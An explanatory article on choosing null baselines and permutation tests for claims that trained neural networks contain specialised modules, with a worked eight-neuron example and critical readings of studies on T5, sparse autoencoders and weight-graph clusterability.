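# Null baselines for claims that a neural network has specialised modules

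## What a claim of specialised modules says, and why it needs a baseline

An artificial neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Usually, nobody assigns a job to any particular neuron.

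Researchers who want to understand a trained network often divide its neurons into groups. The division is a partition if the groups do not overlap and together cover the network. Calling a group a module means claiming that it does an identifiable job largely apart from the rest of the network. Specialisation is the degree to which a group matters for, or responds to, one function more than others. Finding modules is useful because people can study a modular system one part at a time and then combine what they have learned, as Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*.

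Almost any partition of a trained network, even a random one, shows some apparent specialisation. A partition's score therefore means little until we know how arbitrary partitions of the same network would score. The null baseline provides that comparison by giving the distribution of scores when the claimed structure is absent by construction.

### Three claims under one word

*The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), a review of modular networks, says that AI research has no well-defined notion of a neural module. Some writers mean a unit that handles one domain and does not share its information with other units, while others take modularity to imply regularity. In work on trained networks, the term "modularity" covers at least three claims.

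The structural claim is that neurons connect strongly within their group and weakly outside it. Checking this requires only the weights, not the data or activations. Filan and colleagues turn the network into a graph in which each neuron is a node and the strength of the edge between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight connecting them.

The functional claim is that the groups do different jobs. Evidence for it usually comes from ablation, which means switching off or replacing the activity of chosen units to see what the network can no longer do. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses a standard from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A but spares function B, and damage to another part does the reverse. Either result alone is much weaker evidence, because almost any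 damage will impair a fragile function.

The interpretability claim is that a person can say what job each group of neurons does. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) define local specialization as requiring each group to perform a comprehensible sub-task. Checking this directly would require a person to look at every group, so they measured importance and coherence instead. Importance is how much accuracy the network loses without the group, and coherence is how consistently the group's neurons respond to shared features of the input. They concede that neither guarantees a human would understand what the group does.

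A network can have modular structure without functional specialisation. Béna and Goodman found this in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), and *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing the weights into clusters lowers accuracy and does not give the clusters meaningful roles.

Functions can also be separable in a network when no grouping of neurons separates them. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks, then tried to separate two that have no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Their index of double dissociation accounts for both selective impairment and collateral damage. Ablating groups of neurons gave an index of 0.59 in networks with softplus activations but 0.00 in networks with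 tanh activations, where searching for a better assignment of neurons raised it only to 0.08. When they allowed a rotation, so that each "part" became a set of directions mixing many neurons, the index in the tanh networks rose to 0.37, and a more general linear transformation raised it to 0.47. A learned rotation has far more freedom than a choice of groups and needs its own controls, but the result is a good reason not to equate a lack of specialised neurons with a lack of modular computation.

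### Why an arbitrary partition already scores

Some neurons matter far more than others. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked the neurons of language models by their sensitivity to noise in the input and switched them off in that order. Switching off three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion was enough to wreck a model with 72 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model still gave "Paris" as its top answer to a question about the capital of France after two of its three critical neurons were switched off, but "Paris" fell to rank 30,698 when the third was switched off too. A group that happens to contain all three will look indispensable, regardless of what its other neurons do.

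Trained neurons are also correlated. Related tasks use many of the same neurons, so a group that contains several of them by chance will score well on a whole family of tasks. A test that treats each task as separate evidence counts the same chance result many times. This helps explain why *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found "functional experts" even among randomly drawn groups of neurons in the trained language model T5.

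Researchers usually find a partition by running an algorithm that searches for a good one, and there are so many candidates that some will be good by chance. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral calculated this effect for a random graph of 200 nodes in which every pair has a 2% chance of a link. Splitting the nodes at random into seven modules leaves about 8 links inside each module. The best split typically leaves about 36, which puts about 63% of all links inside modules even though the graph was generated without any.

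The usual score for such partitions is the modularity score Q, which is the share of connection weight inside groups minus the share expected if connections were random given each neuron's total weight. The subtraction does not solve the problem, because the best partition of a random network can still score above zero. *Comparing community structure identification* gives the example of a random network with 128 nodes and 1,024 links, whose best partition has a Q of 0.208. Random partitions, however, have an average Q below zero, as McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) explain in *Modularity and random graphs*. If each node is assigned at random to one of k groups, on average 1/k of the links fall inside groups, while the subtracted term is always at least 1/k and sometimes larger. Only the algorithm's partition is selected for a high Q, so comparing it with random partitions of the same graph is,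 in their words, "likely to give a false positive".

### The parts of a test

A test begins with a test statistic, a single number computed the same way for the real partition and for every baseline draw. This number must measure what is being claimed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that appeared to find emotional responses in a dead salmon, lists a mismatch between measurement and claim as a separate failure. In one of its examples, a researcher decodes a concept from a network's activations and reports this as evidence that the network computes the concept.

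The null hypothesis is a precise statement of what it would mean for the structure to be absent. For a partition, it might be that the group labels are unrelated to which neurons connect strongly. Baseline draws are random cases in which the null hypothesis is true. A permutation test generates them by shuffling labels, weights or memberships, and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle.

Suppose there are n draws, and r of them do at least as well as the real partition. The one-sided p-value is

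p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

"One-sided" means that only scores in the direction of the claim count against the claim. If low scores support the claim, r is the number of draws that score as low as the observed score or lower.

The formula adds one to both r and n because the real arrangement counts as one of the draws. If the null hypothesis is true, the real score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top r + 1 is exactly (r + 1)/(n + 1). *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows the problem with using r/n instead. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. The same problem arises when testing thousands of groups of neurons. *Exact testing with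 random permutations* (2014) explains that the formula is exact when the draws all differ from one another and from the real arrangement. If repeats can occur, the formula gives a slightly larger p-value than the exact one.

With n draws, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so 19 draws are just enough to reach 0.05, and the 50 shuffles that Filan and colleagues used for their smaller networks cannot give a p below about 0.02. More draws give p a finer resolution but do not make a weak result stronger.

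A p-value should be reported with a Z-score and an effect size. The Z-score is the distance between the real score and the baseline average, measured in standard deviations of the baseline. The effect size is how much larger the real score is than the typical baseline score. If the baseline draws all lie close together, the Z-score can be huge even when the effect is trivial. Rank and effect size can also disagree in other ways. Hod and colleagues found partitions in which unusually many groups ranked high for importance against random groups, although the average group was no more important than a random one. They counted this as a positive result, which it is for some of the groups.

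### Eight neurons worked by hand

Suppose a network has two layers of four neurons, A1 to A4 and B1 to B4, and every A connects to every B. Before seeing the weights, somebody claims that A1, A2, B1 and B2 form one module and A3, A4, B3 and B4 form another. The weights turn out to be 3 for each of the eight connections within these modules and 1 for each of the eight connections between them, for a total of 32.

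The statistic is the connection weight inside groups. Eight neurons can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, because each split appears twice among the 70 ways to choose four neurons.

| Weight inside groups | Q | Number of splits | What the splits look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.25 | 1 | The claimed split |
| 16 | 0.00 | 16 | Two neurons from each layer, with at least one claimed pair broken up |
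| 14 | −0.06 | 8 | Three from one layer and one from the other, which has two strong partners among the three |
| 10 | −0.19 | 8 | The same, with one strong partner among the three |
| 8 | −0.25 | 1 | A1 and A2 with B3 and B4 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 1 | All the As against all the Bs |

None of the other 34 splits does as well as the claimed one, so r = 0, n = 34 and p = 1/35, or about 0.029. If the claimed split had been A1, A3, B1 and B3 against the rest, 15 other splits would have done equally well and one would have done better, so p would have been 17/35, or about 0.49.

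The average split has 13.7 units of weight inside its groups, which is 43% of the total. Its average Q is −0.07, in line with McDiarmid and Skerman. The claimed split has 1.75 times as much weight inside its groups as the average, and its Z-score is 2.7. Assuming a normal distribution would give a p-value of about 0.004, which is about seven times too small because the 35 scores are not normally distributed.

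Sixteen neurons can be split into two equal groups in 6,435 ways. Networks of realistic size have too many such splits to list, so researchers draw a random sample instead.

This test is valid only if the split was chosen before anyone examined the weights. If an algorithm had searched all 35 splits and reported the best, r would be 0 whatever the weights were, and p would be 1/35 for any eight-neuron network with a single best split, including one with random weights. A fair test of a split found by search has to repeat the search on every baseline network and compare the original network's best score with theirs.

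### What a rejected null establishes

A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis that generated the draws, but not necessarily against others. In the example, many of the 35 splits put three or four neurons from one layer in the same group. Because connections run only between layers, those splits had little chance of a high score. A stricter baseline would use only the 18 splits that put two neurons from each layer in each group. The claimed split is still the best of these, but its p-value rises from 1/35 (about 0.029) to 1/18 (about 0.056), so it is no longer significant at the customary 0.05 level.

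A result that supports one claim does not establish another. The eight-neuron test measures connection weights, so its result would be the same if both groups did the same job or no job at all. Supporting the functional claim would require ablations with their own baseline. Even then, passing would not identify the sub-task that a group performs, as Hod and colleagues say of their method.

Rejecting the null hypothesis also does not rule out other partitions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several incompatible explanations of a network often fit the evidence equally well, and a different partition of the same neurons might beat the same baseline. A permutation test can support the claim that a partition scores better than arbitrary ones, but the claim that its groups are the modules of the network needs an argument against the other candidates.

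Failing to reject the null is even weaker evidence that modules are absent. The test may have used too few draws to reach the threshold at all, or the statistic may have been too noisy to detect a real difference. The separate functions may also lie along directions that no partition of neurons can isolate, as in the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues.

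## Choosing what to compare a division against

The same score can look remarkable or ordinary depending on the baseline. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, simulated 2,825 neurons from a fruit fly larva's brain and measured how much more strongly the network amplifies activity in a single step than in the long run. The ratio was 1.325. A random network of the same size and density gave 2.079, which suggests that the brain's wiring has a large effect. But the ratio averaged 1.309 in 1,000 rewired versions of the brain that preserved each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections and its total outgoing weight. Those coarse properties account for nearly all of the difference between the brain and the random network, although Therianos notes that the rewiring method partly guarantees this agreement.

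Both comparisons are valid. The brain differs from an unstructured random network, but the exact placement of its connections hardly affects this ratio. A baseline should keep every feature that could produce the score without the claimed structure, and remove only that structure.

### Six baselines

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. Researchers run the same analysis on it with the same input data, so only the effects of training are missing. If the trained network scores higher, the architecture, data and measurement method alone cannot explain its score.

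Another useful baseline is a network trained on something else. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) compared each of several networks that solve equations from physics with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. A linear readout from the last hidden layer of a network trained on Burgers' equation recovered one term of the equation with an R² of 0.66, meaning that it explained 66% of the term's variation. The R² was below 0.08 for 95% of the comparison networks. If the comparison had included only untrained networks, the result might have been due to training on any equation.

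A weight shuffle randomly rearranges the trained network's weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their placement. Comparing the trained network with shuffled versions can therefore rule out the possibility that it looks clustered only because a few of its weights are very large. Comparing it with an untrained network cannot, because training changes the values as well as the placement. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a baseline that keeps even more of the trained network. It preserves the size of each block of weights and randomises its direction. None of 5,000 such randomisations had as large a share of specialised neurons as the trained network, which gives a p-value of 1/5,001.

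The modularity score Q contains a much cruder baseline. For two neurons with total weights k₁ and k₂ in a network with total weight m, the formula subtracts k₁k₂/2m as the weight expected between them (*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, 2025). In a layered network, this assigns an expected weight even to neurons in the same layer, which cannot be connected to each other.

To make a random partition, researchers randomly assign the trained network's neurons to groups, matching the number and sizes of groups in the real partition. The network itself does not change, so its activations, correlations and critical neurons stay the same. Comparing the two partitions can rule out the explanation that the network contains specialised neurons but any grouping of them would have produced a similar score. This baseline also takes little compute, because nobody has to train another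 network.

A claim about one particular group needs to be compared with matched random groups, which have the same size and layer as the real group and may share other properties with it. This tests whether any group of that kind would have done as well. Therianos retracted a claim about the lateral horn, a smell centre in the fly brain, because of this control. The lateral horn had stood out from the rewired brains on one measure, but so did 36% of random sets of the same size. The figure was 4.7% for the mushroom body, the insect's learning centre, and Therianos kept that claim.

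Permuted task labels suit claims about which inputs a group responds to. Researchers keep the network, its activations and the groups the same, shuffle the labels that mark each input's task, and then select neurons again. If shuffled labels give equally good results, the selection procedure is enough to explain the results. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes this test, which checks the fitting procedure, from one that uses random directions with the same covariance as the network's activations. The second test checks whether any typical direction would have had the same effect.

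Shuffling can also remove too much structure. When Patil and colleagues shuffled physical quantities across points in space and time, the quantities were no longer smooth. Even a random network computes many smooth functions of its inputs, so every real quantity scored more than five standard deviations higher than its shuffled version. Passing that test was therefore no evidence that the network had learned any physics.

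The last baseline reruns the whole module search on networks or data without modules. This removes only the structure and keeps the advantage an algorithm gains by comparing many partitions. It often has to be combined with another baseline, for example by rerunning the clustering algorithm on every weight-shuffled network.

The table lists the weakest baseline that suffices for each claim. A stricter baseline may still be worth using, but a weaker one does not rule out an obvious alternative explanation.

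| Claim | Weakest baseline that suffices | Why an easier comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training produced the score | Untrained networks put through the full analysis | Random networks preserve information from their inputs, so they can beat chance |
| Training on this particular task produced the score | Networks trained on other tasks | Untrained networks lack the effects of training in general |
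| The placement of the weights makes the network clustered | Weight shuffles, with the clustering rerun on each | Untrained networks also have different weight values |
| A partition chosen in advance groups neurons by function | Random partitions of the same trained network | Formulas that treat functions as independent give too many false positives |
| One particular group does a job | Matched random groups | Groups of another size or from another layer may differ for unrelated reasons |
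| Selected neurons respond to a task | Permuted task labels, with the selection repeated | Among thousands of neurons, some will fit almost any labels |
| An algorithm has found real modules | The whole search rerun on networks or data without modules | Random partitions have not been selected for high scores |

### When a quarter of random groups pass

The study of T5 by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline matters, because it includes a theoretical baseline, random partitions and untrained networks. They examined two language models, Switch Transformer and T5. Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers consist of parallel sub-networks called experts and a router assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) to one of them. Their version had 16 experts in each of these layers. T5 has no experts, so they divided the neurons in each feedforward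 layer of the trained model into 16 groups using MoEfication, a method based on correlations among neurons. This grouping only labels the neurons and doesn't change what T5 computes.

They then looked for neurons that were good at each of 576 "sub-functions", which are yes-or-no classifications. Of these, 529 involve telling apart two senses of a word (semantics), 39 involve recognising correct facts of a certain type (knowledge), and 8 come from standard language tasks. They recorded each neuron's highest activation on each text and scored the neuron by how well this number separated the two classes. For each sub-function, they counted the top 1% of neurons in each layer as specialised.

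If the neurons specialised for a sub-function are unrelated to the grouping, the number in a given expert follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful drawn without replacement from an urn of red and white balls. In a layer of N neurons, K of them specialised for the sub-function, an expert with n neurons will contain Kn/N specialised neurons on average. Zhang and colleagues added up the counts for all M sub-functions in a category, which gives an expected total of MKn/N. They called an expert "functional" if the probability of a total at least as high as its own occurring by chance was below 0.001, assuming the sub-functions are independent.

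They also calculated a modularisation degree, which is the actual total divided by the expected total, averaged over the functional experts. The degree is zero if there are no functional experts. The table gives the percentage of functional experts, with the modularisation degree in brackets. The figures for random partitions are averages over 1,000 repetitions.

| Network and grouping | Semantics | Knowledge | Tasks |
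|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untrained, random partition | 1.6% (0.26) | 0.1% (0.03) | 0.1% (0.02) |
| T5, trained, random partition | 25.2% (1.20) | 6.1% (1.03) | 0.7% (0.22) |
| T5, trained, MoEfication | 33.8% (2.00) | 21.4% (2.69) | 12.0% (3.28) |
| Switch Transformer, untrained, random partition | 0.2% (0.04) | 0.1% (0.02) | 0.1% (0.02) |
| Switch Transformer, trained, random partition | 22.6% (1.04) | 5.2% (0.65) | 0.3% (0.07) |
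| Switch Transformer, trained, its own experts | 35.4% (1.49) | 26.0% (1.56) | 21.9% (1.60) |

In trained T5, a quarter of randomly chosen groups passed the semantics test, although the threshold should have let through only one in a thousand.

The problem is the assumption that sub-functions are independent, when many of them share specialised neurons. A lucky draw of shared neurons counts several times, which leaves the average total unchanged but makes very high and very low totals more common. If the count for one sub-function has variance v, and the counts for two sub-functions have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is

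Mv × [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

If the counts were independent, their correlation ρ would be zero and the variance would be Mv. For random groups, ρ depends only on the overlap. Two sub-functions that each have 1% of the layer's neurons and share a fraction s of them have ρ = (s − 0.01)/0.99.

Even a small overlap has a large effect when there are 529 sub-functions. Suppose pairs of them share 5% of their specialised neurons on average, instead of the 1% expected by chance. Then ρ is about 0.04, the variance is 22 times larger than the formula assumes, and the standard deviation is 4.7 times larger. A threshold that should lie 3.1 standard deviations above the average lies only about 0.65 above it. If the totals are roughly normally distributed, about 26% of random groups will pass, which is close to the 25.2% that Zhang and colleagues found.

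The same calculation explains why the other columns are less affected. At an average overlap of 9%, about 6% of random groups would pass with 39 sub-functions and 0.7% with 8. The false positives in semantics may therefore come mostly from the number of sub-functions rather than an especially strong overlap. In untrained T5, an overlap of 1.2% would be enough to produce the 1.6% in the semantics column.

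An appendix to the study confirms that the adding up is the cause. When Zhang and colleagues tested each sub-function separately, 0.1% of random groups passed in every category, exactly as the formula predicts. Real experts still passed much more often, at rates of 3.0% to 3.9% in T5 and 10.1% to 13.8% in Switch Transformer. These results are better evidence than the headline percentages that experts group together neurons with similar functions.

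A random partition gives a fair comparison for the totals because it uses the same neurons with the same overlaps. Chance effects in shared neurons therefore raise the totals for random groups as much as for real ones. The p-value from the formula is then only a score, and the evidence is the difference between the real and random partitions.

Comparing against a random partition reverses the order of the categories. In T5, semantics has the highest percentage of functional experts, but only 1.3 times as many as a random partition. The ratio is 3.5 for knowledge and 17 for tasks. In Switch Transformer, the ratios are 1.6, 5 and 73 respectively. The evidence for specialisation is therefore weakest for semantics.

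The modularisation degrees are harder to compare. Every functional expert has more than its expected share of specialised neurons, so its degree must be above 1. An average of 0.22 is possible only because many cases had no functional experts and counted as zero. The gap between 0.22 and 3.28 in the tasks column therefore mostly reflects how rarely random groups qualify as functional experts, and shows little about how concentrated specialised neurons are in the groups that do.

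Zhang and colleagues reported only the average of the 1,000 random partitions, so readers cannot tell how often a random partition did as well as the real one. They also did not report what happens when MoEfication divides an untrained T5. Neurons with correlated activations will tend to do well on the same sub-functions, so a method that groups them together might produce functional experts even without training. Random partitions cannot test this, because they break up groups of correlated neurons.

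Zhang and colleagues also disturbed or removed experts. For T5, they divided the layers into 96 experts and added noise to those that best predicted several language tasks. Disturbing 10% of the experts in the last four layers cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of random guessing. Above 6%, disturbing experts did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually selected neurons. They did not disturb the best-scoring groups from a random partition, which would have shown whether the grouping itself mattered.

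In Switch Transformer, the effects were small. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 74.5% when the model could use only functional experts, 72.8% when it could use only the same number of other experts, and 73.2% with no restriction. On most individual tasks, results varied by one to four percentage points between training runs, so the 1.7-point difference between the two groups is only weak evidence that functional experts do a distinct job.

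Random partitions were more useful for studying how the experts develop. The ranking of experts by how well they predict each sub-function settled after about 15% of training, compared with about 75% for individual neurons. Some of this difference is expected, because an average over many neurons fluctuates less than a single neuron. But the ranking of experts also settled faster than the ranking of random groups of neurons, which averaging cannot explain.

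### The limits of an untrained network

Comparing a partition with an untrained network doesn't separate the effect of the partition from the effect of training. In Zhang and colleagues' study of T5, the figure for semantics was 33.8% for the MoEfication partition, 25.2% for random groups of neurons in the trained network, and 1.6% for the untrained network. Nearly three quarters of the difference between the MoEfication partition and the untrained network therefore has nothing to do with how MoEfication grouped the neurons.

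The ranking argument behind a permutation test does not apply to an untrained network, because we already know that training has changed the weights. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded brain responses, therefore describes its random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null". These models help show how much training adds beyond the architecture, tokenisation and fitted readout. A small p-value would not identify which effect of training was responsible for a difference.

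The opposite problem arises when a trained network does no better than an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example from BERT, an older language model. Simple classifiers trained on its activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only classifiers trained on the middle layers did significantly better than this baseline. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the representations of individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

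The best-known case is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down another network's activations into many learned components called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each latent corresponds to a concept people can understand. To check this automatically, they have a language model describe what activates a latent, then test how well the description predicts where else in a text the latent is active.

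Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, automated interpretability scores showed that latents from the random models were about as easy to describe as those from the trained ones. The difference was greater in the smallest models than in the larger ones. When the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, the scores fell to near chance, so high scores required consistent inputs but not a trained network.

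The most likely reason is that many latents from the random models respond to just one token, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and this measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Some latents in the trained models responded to many different tokens and were still easy to describe, which the researchers regard as a sign of more complex concepts.

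Random networks can preserve such structure because language is sparse, meaning that any particular word or concept appears only rarely. In simple simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks preserve sparse structure in their inputs and may even strengthen it. They leave open whether preserving or strengthening matters more in language models. Their result shows that the usual score is a poor test of whether sparse autoencoders find learned structure in trained models, but they don't claim that the autoencoders find none.

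Other work supports this narrower reading. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which similar scores did distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones, and another in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and also found high scores for a random model, but the random model's latents did not reappear when the researchers retrained the sparse autoencoder from a different starting point. Testing whether latents reappear can therefore show a difference between trained and random models that the description scores do not, although reappearing is not direct evidence that a latent has a function.

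The result also depends on what "untrained" means. Heap and colleagues tried both the models' original starting weights and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The models with new random weights resembled the trained models more closely by several measures, perhaps because the overall size of the weights matters. They also tried keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input.

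Keeping the trained embeddings in a random baseline changes which claim it tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment with Pythia in which a readout predicts the location of places from their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers placed after the trained embeddings reduced it to about 0.38, while the trained layers did somewhat better. This shows that the later layers contribute something to the representation of location. Replacing the embeddings as well would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned about location, and the embeddings would have accounted for much of the result.

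Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise how they divide it, as with a random partition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this by fixing parts of the sparse autoencoder at random values or keeping them close to their random starting points. These baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary sparse autoencoders on ease of description, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting particular concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's answers.

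These figures make the random baselines look slightly better than they are. The most successful version let each latent's direction move away from its random starting point, provided their cosine similarity stayed at 0.8 or above. At that limit, the learned part of the direction is 60% as long as the whole. With fixed directions, the score for targeted changes was between 0.57 and 0.62, well below the 0.72 to 0.74 of ordinary sparse autoencoders. In concept detection, however, fixed random directions scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands some will match almost any concept by chance.

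## Testing a division found in the weights

Researchers who test the structural claim rarely have a partition in mind beforehand, so they usually use an algorithm to find one in the weights. Filan and colleagues compared the partition found in each trained image classifier with those found in copies of that network with shuffled weights.

### Scoring a partition with the n-cut

For a fully connected network, the graph of absolute weights includes the input pixels and the outputs. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, and each filter produces a channel. For these networks, Filan and colleagues used channels as nodes and added up the absolute filter weights linking each pair. They left out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

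The graph ignores the biases and the signs of the weights, both of which affect what the network computes. It also depends on how the weights are scaled, which the network's behaviour does not determine. If a neuron has the common ReLU activation, doubling its bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights changes the graph but not the output.

The score for a partition into groups X₁ to Xₖ is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

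n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the connection weight leaving group i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of its neurons' total connection weights. A connection inside the group counts twice in vol(Xᵢ), once for each end.

In the earlier example of eight neurons, each claimed module has 12 units of weight inside it, and 8 units run between the two modules. Each module's volume is therefore 2 × 12 + 8 = 32, and the n-cut is 8/32 + 8/32 = 0.5. The average n-cut of the 35 possible splits is 1.14. Separating all the As from all the Bs gives 32/32 + 32/32 = 2, the worst possible score for two groups.

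The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by the number of groups, which gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group. Twelve equal groups drawn at random would each keep about one twelfth of their weight inside, so their n-cut would be about 11.

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is computationally infeasible for large networks, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. It has three steps:

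1. Calculate the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), where A is the table of connection weights and D is a diagonal table of each neuron's total weight.
2. Take the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each one assigns a number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers.
3. Treat each neuron's k numbers as coordinates, and group nearby points with the standard k-means algorithm.

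In the eight-neuron example, the first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, so it can't separate them. The second gives +1 to A1, A2, B1 and B2 and −1 to the others, so k-means recovers the two modules.

### Absolute and relative clusterability

Filan and colleagues used 12 groups for their main results. They shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, ran spectral clustering on every shuffled network, and counted how many had an n-cut as low as the original's. For convolutional networks, they shuffled the links between channels, which kept each small filter intact.

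They call a network more absolutely clusterable if its n-cut is lower, and relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with shuffled versions of itself. Training can improve the first measure and still leave a network less clusterable than its shuffles. Their fully connected networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, and averaged 9.06 after training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an L1 penalty (which pushes weights towards zero). Training had made the networks more absolutely clusterable, but their shuffled versions averaged 6.50, so the placement of the weights made them less clusterable than chance.

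A network's absolute clusterability is weak evidence of what training did. Inception-V3, a large image classifier, has an n-cut of 2.906, the lowest of the six large networks that Filan and colleagues tested. They attribute this to the parallel branches in its architecture. Shuffling the weights preserves both the branches and the weight values, and the shuffled versions averaged 2.938, so the architecture and the weight values account for nearly all of the low score.

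### Results by architecture

The table gives average n-cuts for some of the smaller networks. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training, and pruning removes the weakest weights, here until 90% are gone. An L2 penalty discourages large weights. VGG is a family of deep convolutional networks, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

| Network and training | Trained | Shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
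|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, L1 and pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, L2 | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
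| Small convolutional, MNIST, dropout and pruned | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The result is most consistent for fully connected networks. Across MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, all 40 networks trained without an L1 or L2 penalty divided more cleanly into groups than any of their shuffled versions. The effect is modest, however. In the MNIST networks with dropout and pruning, about 30% of the groups' connection weight was internal, compared with 23% in the shuffled versions.

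Small convolutional networks mostly failed the test. None of the 40 pruned ones beat all of their shuffles, and only 3 of the 30 unpruned ones trained without an L2 penalty did. Among VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, 9 of the 10 that used both dropout and pruning passed, but only 1 of the other 40 did. Filan and colleagues note that dropout is standard practice for such networks and pruning is not.

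They also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, comparing each with 100 shuffles. They summarise these networks as more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffles. The reported p-values imply that five of them beat all 100 and Inception-V3 beat 99.

| Network | Trained | Shuffled | Reduction in n-cut | Distance from shuffled average, in standard deviations |
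|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 5.0% | 22 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 4.2% | 8 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% | 2 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.9% | about 57 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1.4% | about 60 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 1.1% | 5 |

The p-values are almost the same across the networks, but the effect sizes differ. ResNet-34's n-cut is less than 1% below the average for its shuffles, but that is dozens of standard deviations because the shuffles hardly differ from one another. ResNet-18 has the largest reduction in n-cut and the smallest Z-score. The results cover only one trained copy of each network, so they cannot show how much clusterability varies between training runs.

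### Nearly disconnected groups

The n-cut counts every group equally, whatever its size. A pair of neurons that connect strongly to each other and hardly at all to the rest of the network adds almost nothing to the total. Suppose that 11 of the 12 groups are tiny and each has 1% of its weight going to other groups, while the last group contains all the other neurons. The n-cut will be only slightly above 0.11, even if the last group has no internal structure.

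When Filan and colleagues used L2 penalties, some networks had n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected. They discarded these networks and retrained until the n-cut was well above zero, because the low scores did not reflect the bulk of the network. This was reasonable, but it means the scores helped determine which networks they analysed. A fair comparison would have to apply the same rule to the shuffled networks.

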